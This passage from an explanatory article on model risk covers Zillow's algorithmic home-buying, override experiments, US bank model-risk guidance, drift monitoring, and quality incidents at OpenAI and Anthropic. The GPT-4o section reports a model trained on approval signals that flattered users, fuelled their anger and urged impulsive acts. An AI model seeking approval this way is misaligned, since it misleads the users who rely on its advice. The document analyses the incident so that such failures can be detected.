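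Zillow said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. This low rate is consistent with considerable adverse selection but does not prove it, because many owners may have refused offers that were too low or decided not to move. Adverse selection alone cannot explain why Zillow made a good profit in the second quarter and a large loss in the fourth. It could have worsened in between if local owners noticed that price growth was slowing before the model's estimates reflected it.

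Management's role is the least disputed, at least in how many homes Zillow bought. Parker said the company had decided to buy faster after a good first quarter. If Zillow had bought 3,805 homes again in the third quarter, the same error per home would have cost about 40% as much.

The effect of the overlays is harder to judge. Zillow's result per home fell by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters. Overlays of the alleged size would account for roughly 30% to 60% of that fall. The rest would have to come from slower price growth, adverse selection, repair delays and a hurried closing sale. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every home Zillow sold in the fourth quarter carried an overlay.

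Zillow's published averages cover only the homes it sold, so they can't be used to separate these causes. A company could tell them apart by recording the model's forecast, the final offer and the owner's answer for every home, then finding out what each home eventually sold for, even if the owner sold it to someone else. If the model overestimated prices equally whether owners accepted or rejected the offer, the market had probably changed. If it overestimated mainly the homes whose owners accepted, adverse selection is more likely. If the forecasts were accurate but the offers were too high given those forecasts, the managers were responsible.

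### Other companies that bought homes with algorithms

Opendoor, Offerpad and RedfinNow, which Zillow (2021) listed as its main rivals in 2021, faced the same market. According to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, the typical gap between purchase and resale price across such companies fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. The market therefore seems to have hurt more than one company, though Zillow made about a third of the purchases that quarter.

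Opendoor was still the largest company of this kind in mid-2025, according to Williams (2025), in *Opendoor Pays $39 Million to Settle Claims It Misrepresented Predictive Powers*. Its revenue had fallen from $5.2 billion in the first quarter of 2022 to $1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Only a couple of companies were still trying to make the business work on its own.

Opendoor's investors also sued, over the company's claims that its algorithms could adjust to market conditions. They alleged that its success in 2020 and 2021 had depended partly on staff lowering the automated offers, and that it later had to ask estate agents to help sell homes its algorithms could not price. Opendoor settled without admitting wrongdoing.

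If both sets of allegations are true, staff at Opendoor lowered the model's offers while staff at Zillow raised them. Opendoor fared better in 2021, but two companies are too few to show that the staff's changes were the reason. Zillow also had a profitable internet business to return to, so it may have closed its home-buying service sooner than it otherwise would have.

### A retailer that blocked some overrides at random

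Zillow has no record of what would have happened if its managers had not changed the offers. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) provides this kind of evidence for a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended which products to stock, and its merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could override the recommendations. The experiment randomly determined whether an override took effect.

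Merchants presumably override the software on products they consider unusual, so comparing those products with all the others would mix the merchants' skill with differences between the products. The retailer blocked some overrides at random, which let it see how products that merchants wanted to treat differently performed when it followed the software.

Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants' overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, so the overrides failed the break-even condition for human checks. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

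A likely reason is that the software learns from past sales. For a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years, the records contain most of what anyone could know, and a merchant who disagrees is probably reacting to a recent good or bad week. A part for a three-year-old car has few past sales, but the merchant may know that the car is popular and that its warranty is about to expire, after which more owners will go to independent garages. People can add the most when past data are uninformative, if they know something relevant.

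*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at another large retailer and describes a similar pattern. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when the managers were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy.

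Zillow's managers may have faced both situations at once. House prices were behaving unlike anything in the models' data, which is a good reason to consult people. But the company had promised investors 5,000 purchases a month, and the managers allegedly adjusted the offers because they were missing their targets.

The car-parts result comes from one retailer, and the overall loss depends on that retailer's mix of products. A fashion shop that replaces its range every season might find that overrides help on average. Other organisations can run the same kind of test. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, for example, designed a pricing experiment that covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and selectively blocked price changes that managers had proposed.

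### Keeping score of overrides

An organisation that wants to know where its employees improve on a model can start by logging every override, with the model's recommendation, the employee's decision, the date and the reason. Employees should enter the reason before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards they can make one up to fit it. Having them choose from a short list, such as "new product" or "information missing from the data", lets the organisation group similar cases.

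An employee's change to a forecast is easy to score. Suppose the model predicts that a home will sell for $400,000, an analyst raises this to $416,000 because a railway station is about to open nearby, and the home sells for $410,000. The model was wrong by $10,000 and the analyst by $6,000, so the override scores +$4,000.

Stock decisions are harder to score because nobody sees how a product would have sold if the shop had done the opposite. The retailer solved this by blocking some overrides at random. The lender can score loans that an officer approved against the model's advice by waiting to see whether they are repaid. To score the officer's refusals of applicants the model would have approved, it would have to grant a random sample of those loans anyway.

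The lender or retailer can then add up the scores for each type of case. These figures are invented:

| Products | Overrides | Average effect on profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 20 | +$50 | +$1,000 |
| Mature or declining | 80 | −$25 | −$2,000 |
| All | 100 | −$10 | −$1,000 |

A manager who saw only the last row might ban overrides and save $1,000. It would be better to allow them only for growing products, which would avoid the losses and keep a $1,000 gain. The lender's equivalent of growing products might be the self-employed applicants it has few records on.

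The score of a single override, like the outcome of a single loan, is unreliable. If the scores of house price overrides typically vary by $10,000 around their average, it takes about 100 of them to distinguish an average gain of $2,000 from luck. Few employees will make that many overrides of one kind in a year, so an organisation will usually have to judge types of override rather than individual employees. Judging types of override also makes employees less likely to stop overriding the model for fear of a bad score.

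The calculation assumes that each override is a separate judgement. A 5% overlay on every offer is a single bet on the market, even if it applies to 9,000 homes. In a rising market nearly all 9,000 scores would be positive, but they would be no evidence that the overlay would work in the next quarter. A company should therefore score a blanket adjustment once per period, and someone other than the managers responsible for the purchase target should approve it.

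Permission to override should also expire, because the software's records on a growing product improve as the product matures. The retailer could keep blocking a small random share of the overrides it permits and allow a small share of those it normally blocks, so that it notices when the merchants start to outperform the software on different products.

For a business like Zillow's, the main weakness of scoring is that the results arrive late. Homes bought with an overlay in June might not sell until the autumn, and by the end of September the company had bought 9,680 more. It could have looked for earlier signs, such as how long homes stayed on the market and how often it had to cut the asking price. By the end of October, analysts at the bank KeyBanc could see that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. It would have been safer to use the overlay on a few hundred homes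 and wait for most of them to sell before extending it to the rest, but Zillow would then have bought fewer homes that summer and fallen further behind its target.

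## How US banks keep reviewing their models

If the investors' account of Zillow is right, managers with a purchase target to meet decided how far to raise the models' offers. American bank regulators have warned since 2011 against leaving a model's review to the people who use it. Users seldom question results that benefit them, and they may think a model is safe simply because its results so far have been good.

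The warning comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank, and the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced it with a shorter text of the same title, SR 26-2. The new text keeps the main ideas but gives banks much more freedom in how they apply them.

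Both texts deal with model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Staff can misuse a sound model unintentionally, for example by continuing to use it after the bank's customers have changed in ways its developers didn't anticipate.

### From the inventory to redevelopment

A bank keeps an inventory of the models in use or under development so that it knows which ones to review. The lender's entry for its credit model might record what the model predicts, which loans it covers, where its data come from and when someone last tested it. AccComp's managers could have used such a record before they withdrew their accounting software. An inventory also shows which models depend on the same data. If one credit score determines approvals, interest rates and the money the bank sets aside for losses, an error in the score affects all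 three.

The bank then decides how much scrutiny to give each model. Under the 2026 guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A model used to approve $2 billion of mortgages is material, and a much smaller one may be too if the bank needs it to comply with a regulation. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch probably is not. The bank may only need to list that model, monitor its performance and notice if people start using it for something more important.

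Effective challenge is critical review of a model by experts who are independent and have the standing to get it changed. This excludes a junior analyst who finds an error but cannot delay the launch, and an executive whose bonus depends on the number of loans. User complaints are no substitute because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011, users concentrate on whatever affects their own results. Loan officers, for example, will soon complain if the model refuses good customers, but have little reason to do so if it approves too many bad ones.

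Before the bank first uses the model, reviewers normally check its conceptual soundness, which means whether its design, assumptions and data suit its intended purpose. A reviewer of the lender's model might notice that all its records come from years of low unemployment. If a model is too complex to follow in detail, reviewers can compare its results with those of a simpler one. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before this work is finished, but should then limit its use or watch it more closely.

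In outcomes analysis, the bank compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, the bank should expect about 50 defaults. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 36 and 64 if borrowers defaulted independently of one another, so 80 defaults would need explaining. (Borrowers in a town with one big employer do not default independently, which makes the real range wider.)

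In ongoing monitoring, banks repeat these checks as products, customers, data and markets change. When a model's performance falls, the bank can add an overlay to the output, as Zillow's managers allegedly did. It can also recalibrate the model, which corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of applicants, or redevelop it with new data or variables.

The same principles apply to models a bank buys. The supplier may refuse to reveal the code, but the bank can still test the model on its own closed loans, much as hospitals tested Epic's sepsis alarm on their own patients.

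### What the agencies changed in 2026

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review | Every model at least once a year | No fixed interval; depends on the model and its materiality |
| If a bank does not comply | Written as supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance itself |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
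| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods; excludes simple spreadsheets and fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The annual review in the 2011 guidance could simply confirm that earlier work still held, without a full validation, but many banks organised their work around fixed validation cycles. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that they need not validate their models every year, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the new guidance.

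Supervisory criticism is a finding by bank examiners that something needs fixing. The agencies' promise not to issue one for non-compliance with the guidance is a smaller change than it seems, because under rules they adopted in 2021, guidance already lacked the force of law. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who finds that a bank has not monitored its credit model for three years would therefore have to show that this endangers the bank, rather than simply point to the guidance.

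A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still fall within the scope of the guidance if it has many complex models. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's covering letter, had included every banking organisation the agency supervised.

### Tailoring or weaker review

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter introducing the new text, cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and feedback from banks as reasons for the change. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, reports complaints that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. A bank with three simple models bought from suppliers may well spend more on specialist reviews than it could ever lose through the models.

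Reviewing models on fixed dates is also a poor way to catch drift. If the factory in the lender's town gets into trouble in February, a validation in January is too early to detect the effect, and one in December is ten months late. A team that spends less time re-examining stable, unimportant models could check the credit model every month.

The opposing argument is that banks have an incentive to cut back on review, because they pay for it every year but see the benefit only when something has gone wrong. A bank that cuts back on validation will look as healthy as before until conditions change, as AccComp did in its years with the software, and examiners now have fewer grounds to criticise it in the meantime.

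The agencies also removed much of the practical guidance, including, according to Orrick, detailed discussions of early-warning measures, verifying computer code and analysing overrides. Analysing overrides might show a bank where its staff improve on the model, as it did for the car-parts retailer. The new text also puts less weight on keeping validators organisationally separate from developers. The agencies now say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure, although they still list independence as a condition of effective challenge.

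Supervisors may be less able to notice weak reviews. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes cuts that reduced the number of experienced examiners, and a proposal by the OCC and FDIC to raise the threshold for formal findings. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to withdraw policies that limit examiners' powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, though her letter was about enforcement in general, not SR 26-2.

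The agencies published no figures with the guidance on how many faulty models annual reviews had caught or what the reviews had cost, so the dispute rests on reasoning. Matching the effort of review to a model's materiality is sensible. The weaker emphasis on separation is harder to defend, because the incentives that the regulators described in 2011 exist in banks of any size.

### Generative AI and agents

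SR 26-2 covers a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but not a chatbot that answers customers or an AI agent that moves money. The agencies called such systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their general risk management. They also promised to issue a request for information (a formal invitation to comment) on banks' use of AI.

By June, examiners were already asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were also asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

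On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls by the Trump administration's term, "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But the framework tells examiners that validating a system once may not be enough if the system can give different answers to the same question, or if a supplier can update it without the bank noticing.

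The OCC also warns examiners about human review that is only a formality. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does, and clicking a button to approve it may not count as oversight.

In April the agencies defined a model by its complexity, whereas the OCC's later framework sorts systems mainly by the consequences of a mistake. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers, from tools under human control with no access to customer data to systems that act with significant autonomy and can affect customers' money. A simple rule-based agent that makes payments can therefore rank as riskier than an advanced language model that drafts internal memos. The OCC's approach seems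 better suited to credit models as well, since a crude rule can refuse as many applicants as a sophisticated model.

One agency issued the framework, and it binds only that agency's examiners. Steptoe's mid-November background account mentions a similar framework that state supervisors issued in September, but not the promised joint request for information. There is still no equivalent of SR 26-2 for generative AI.

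### Monitoring a credit score

Banks often monitor a credit score with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved from the mix the model was built on. Analysts divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band with the share they expected:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

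Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender expected half its applicants to have high scores, but now only 30% do.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | +0.69 | 0.14 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.24 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another. The index is zero only if every share is exactly as expected.

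Many analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change, and above 0.25 as a major one. Others set the threshold for a major change at 0.2, so they would call the lender's 0.24 major. These thresholds are rules of thumb that nobody derived from the losses a given shift causes.

The PSI also depends on how analysts draw the bands. If the lender merged its middle and low bands, the PSI for the same applicants would be 0.17. Small samples also inflate the PSI. With ten equal bands and only 100 new applicants, it would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, so a small branch would often get false alarms.

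A more serious weakness is that the index ignores outcomes. In this invented example, the lender again accepts everyone:

| | At the start | More low scores | Same scores, more defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with high, middle and low scores | 50%, 30%, 20% | 30%, 30%, 40% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Default rate in each band | 1%, 4%, 10% | 1%, 4%, 10% | 2%, 8%, 20% |
| PSI | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Default rate the model predicts | 3.7% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
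| Actual default rate | 3.7% | 5.5% | 7.4% |

The PSI rises when more borrowers fall into the riskier bands, even if the model still predicts each band's default rate correctly. This is input shift. The alarm is still useful because the lender has to prepare for more defaults, but it does not mean the model has failed. Under concept drift, the PSI can stay at zero even when the model underestimates every borrower's risk by half.

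The area under the curve would not reveal the doubling either, because it measures only how well the score ranks borrowers. In this example it even rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.75. To find the problem, the lender has to compare predicted and actual default rates within each band.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

That comparison takes time. If the lender counts a loan as in default after three missed monthly payments, a loan it makes in January cannot default before spring, and most defaults come later. To check a prediction about a loan's first twelve months, the lender has to wait twelve months, and by then it has used the same model to make another year's loans.

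The lender can get an earlier sign by comparing loans at the same age. If 3% of borrowers who took out loans this January have missed a payment by April, compared with 1.5% at the same point a year earlier, something has probably changed. Missed payments are only a warning of defaults, because some of these borrowers will catch up.

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that refuses a group of people who would have repaid can still have an excellent record on approved loans. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants would reveal the mistake. Suppose the lender approves 200 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and 40 default. If each default costs $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $500, the test costs $120,000. The lender learns that about 20% of refused applicants would default, give or take 5.5 percentage points.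 Borrowers who default also end up with debts and a damaged credit record, so the lender should keep the loans small and leave out applicants who clearly could not afford them.

Some companies already run such tests. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven group discussions with 37 people who build or run models at six organisations. Teams at a financial technology company and an online retailer deliberately ignored the model's predictions for a small share of cases to see what happened. Two other teams, one at a bank, said regulation or the risk to the business prevented them from doing this.

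### What teams do in practice

Three of the seven discussions were with banking teams, two of them at the same bank. The researchers rated monitoring at that bank as early-stage, meaning staff did most checks by hand and rarely acted on what they tracked. Six of the seven groups watched for changes in their models' predictions. Four groups, none of them in banking, tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses.

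This is surprising because US bank regulators have recommended outcomes analysis since 2011. But most of the participants were engineers and data scientists, and a bank's validation department may do this analysis separately. The organisations are also anonymous and may not be American.

Faulty data caused more trouble than changes among customers. Six of the groups described problems such as tables that had not updated or columns that arrived empty. At one online retailer, a badly written filter excluded a quarter of the data, and the team did not notice for some months. Teams often learned of a problem when a colleague saw a strange result and complained.

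A participant at one of the banks said the team had perhaps a hundred times as many decision rules as models, and regarded each rule as a simple model. SR 26-2 excludes fixed rules from its definition of a model. A bank that reviews only what the guidance covers could monitor its credit score closely but miss an error in the cut-off it uses to refuse credit.

Alarms based on changes in the data are unreliable evidence that accuracy has fallen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between the two, though it did not measure the correlation. It also notes that losing a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while slightly outdated values in one important column can do real damage. One team in the 2025 discussions reduced its false alarms by reacting only when several signals,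 such as missing values and predictions, changed together.

Analysts can also try to estimate a model's current accuracy before the outcomes arrive. One method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If the share of applicants with low scores has doubled, each old borrower with a low score counts double. This works if only the mix of applicants has changed. Another method assumes that the applicants are the same but their data have been distorted.

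The 2026 paper shows what happens when analysts choose the wrong method. The researchers used records from a music streaming service and a model that predicted which users would cancel. In one test, users became less active. In another, a simulated data fault recorded zero activity for half the users, whatever they had done. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

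| What changed | Assume accuracy is unchanged | Reweight old cases | Assume distorted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than if the analysts had done nothing. Both methods also assume that the real link between people's circumstances and their outcomes stays the same, so neither would detect the doubling of defaults in the lender's example.

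It is hard to say how well any of these tools work in a real company. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had been tested offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had been tested in live use. The review excluded methods that no practitioner had developed or used, so the evidence for the field as a whole is probably thinner still. It also found that software does most of the work of detecting problems, while people still do much of the work of finding the cause and deciding how to respond.

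### When retraining is the wrong response

Many teams respond to a drop in accuracy by refitting the model to recent data. If a data fault caused the drop, refitting builds the fault into the model. Suppose a broken link between two databases sets the recorded income of half the lender's applicants to zero. The refitted model will predict that people with no income often repay, and will be wrong again once someone repairs the link. The lender should check its data first. One sign of a data fault is a shift that appears in every group of customers at once. When this happened at the financial technology company, the cause was a failure in another system that supplied its data.

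Retraining can also fail because the change is temporary. The same company told Leest and colleagues that its model sometimes adapted to a passing event and then performed worse when the event ended. A lender could make this mistake after a payment holiday. If 4% of borrowers normally default but only 1% do during a six-month holiday, a model refitted to a year of loans, half of them from the holiday, will predict a default rate of 2.5%, which will be too low once the holiday ends. An overlay with an end date would be safer.

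In the example where defaults doubled in every band, recalibration is enough, because the score still ranks borrowers correctly and only the probabilities are too low. If only salaried borrowers had become riskier, the ranking would be wrong and the lender would need to refit or redevelop the model. Where staff have acted on a model's warnings, as with the sepsis alarm, the new records may show fewer bad outcomes partly because the warnings worked.

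Before replacing the old model, the lender can compare it with the refitted one on loans made after those used for refitting. Bankers call this out-of-time testing, and SR 26-2 lists it among the ways to test a model. The choice of test period can change which model looks better. The model refitted during the payment holiday would look better than the old one on loans from the holiday's last months, but worse on loans from the months that followed.

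## Two AI laboratories that missed changes in their own models

A bank that refits its own credit model knows that the model has changed and can test the new version before using it. An organisation that uses a supplier's language model may not know, because the supplier can change the model, or the software around it, without telling customers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main suppliers, each released changes that made their models worse, and neither company's tests caught the problem in time. Both later published unusually detailed accounts of what had happened, but outsiders cannot check most of what they contain.

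### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the next year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these updates are made. Staff first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, and the training software scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

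The April 2025 update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean that a model seeks human approval, especially through flattery or agreement, instead of giving better answers.

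Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can be harmful in combination. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
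| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If two changes each add 25 percentage points to the weight on approval, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Training then makes flattery more likely.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to each new OpenAI model, because they may notice things the other tests miss. Some said this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process included no test for it.

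OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the company released it because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This shorter account attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

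OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected people to find the change fairly subtle. One participant in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on the company's forum, asked for a change log and the option to defer or decline updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first account thin but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage.

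### Good results against a vague objection

The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The user trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so it would probably do well in the trial whether or not its advice had improved. The trial also measured which answers people preferred and how they used ChatGPT, but flattery could improve those figures too.

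OpenAI's testers were reacting to something that the tests did not measure, much like the car-parts merchants who knew things about new products that were not in the sales records. It is hard to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI does not report how many of them objected, or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If some testers feel uneasy about every update, their unease about this one means little. A laboratory could learn how much weight to give each tester's opinion by recording it before a release and comparing it with what happens afterwards, as a retailer can do with its managers' overrides.

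A vague objection can also be a reason to look further before deciding. OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations bothered them, written a few dozen prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, and compared the old and new versions' responses. That might have delayed the release by a few days, a short delay for a product with 500 million users.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, and heeding testers' impressions could catch faults that nobody has thought of. But the commitment to block releases will be hardest to keep when all the measurements are favourable. OpenAI does not say who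 can block a release, so it is unclear whether testers now have the standing that bank regulators expect a model's reviewers to have.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

OpenAI had changed its model, but Anthropic's trouble in 2025 came from the computers and software that ran its unchanged Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September.

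| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Answers occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Word selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 4 September |

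The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks at random among the likely ones. On some of Anthropic's hardware, a shortcut for finding the most likely words occasionally gave completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 hid this fault until engineers removed the fix in August, thinking they had solved the underlying problem. AccComp similarly withdrew its accounting software without knowing everything the software did. The fault came and went, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

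The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong kind of server. A user with one misrouted request was likely to have later requests sent to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request misrouted.

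Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Noise can easily hide a fault that affects few requests. For example, if a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% on a faulty server, and 0.8% of the questions in a 1,000-question test reach such a server, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Chance can move it by about 2.5 points either way. Even if 16% of the questions reached a faulty server, the score would fall by only 3.2 points, slightly more than chance could explain.

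Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. They rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect this with the routine change made that day. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic said on its public status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

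Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguished a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It still asked users to report problems, because specific examples had helped it separate the three faults.

### Another round of complaints in 2026

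Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic had to explain a second decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the programming tool and related products. The models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

In March, Anthropic reduced how long the model thinks by default, because long pauses made the tool look frozen. From its tests, the company had correctly predicted slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, but it misjudged what users wanted and reversed the change after they complained.

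The second change contained a programming error. The tool was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so the model lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions. The error passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated change had hidden it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

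The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Willison (2026) wrote that the many complaints turned out to have real causes. Anthropic again credited users who had sent specific examples. It promised to have more staff use the exact version customers use, to test every change to the tool's instructions on a broad set of cases, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Some of these promises resemble those of 2025, which suggests how hard it is to test everything that affects an answer.

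### What a customer can do about a rented model

Suppose the lender rents a language model to read applicants' letters and flag any claim that their payslips contradict. If the supplier makes the model more agreeable, it may start to accept weak explanations. This differs from dataset shift because the applicants and their repayments are the same and only the model has changed. Comparing this month's applications with last year's would not reveal the change, but a sudden fall in the number of flags might.

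Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a name that may later refer to a newer one. Where a supplier offers this, the lender can test a new version before switching to it. But pinning keeps only the model constant, so it would not have protected anyone from the routing fault, which affected requests to an unchanged model, or from the changes to Claude Code. A supplier can also retire the pinned version, so the lender should test a replacement while the old one is still available. Until it switches, the lender keeps the old version's flaws, and its applicants may change even if the model does not.

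A regression test is a fixed set of cases that an organisation reruns after each change to check that what used to work still does. The lender could assemble 200 old letters, record which ones contain a false claim, and compare the old and new versions letter by letter. If the new version gets 16 letters wrong that the old one got right, and corrects only 6 of the old one's errors, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20, which is enough reason to delay the switch and read the 16 letters.

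Suppliers do not always announce changes, so the lender should also run the test on a schedule, perhaps every night. Running each letter more than once helps, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Such a test is poor at finding intermittent faults. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as at first with Sonnet 4, a run of 200 letters will include fewer than two misrouted requests on average, and about one run in five will include none. The test also covers only what its designers thought of. OpenAI had far more tests than any lender will have, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The lender could add letters in which the applicant is charming and wrong, but some other weakness will remain untested. The set of letters also becomes outdated, since letters from three years ago may not contain the kinds of false claim applicants make now.

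Staff can check a random sample of the model's current answers to find problems that the fixed cases miss. If they read 50 a week, they have about a one in three chance in a given week of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of answers. They may not recognise it, because a sycophantic summary can read well by itself, so reviewers should judge the letter and payslips before they see what the model wrote. The lender has an advantage over Anthropic because it already handles these letters in its own work, though it must still protect applicants' privacy.

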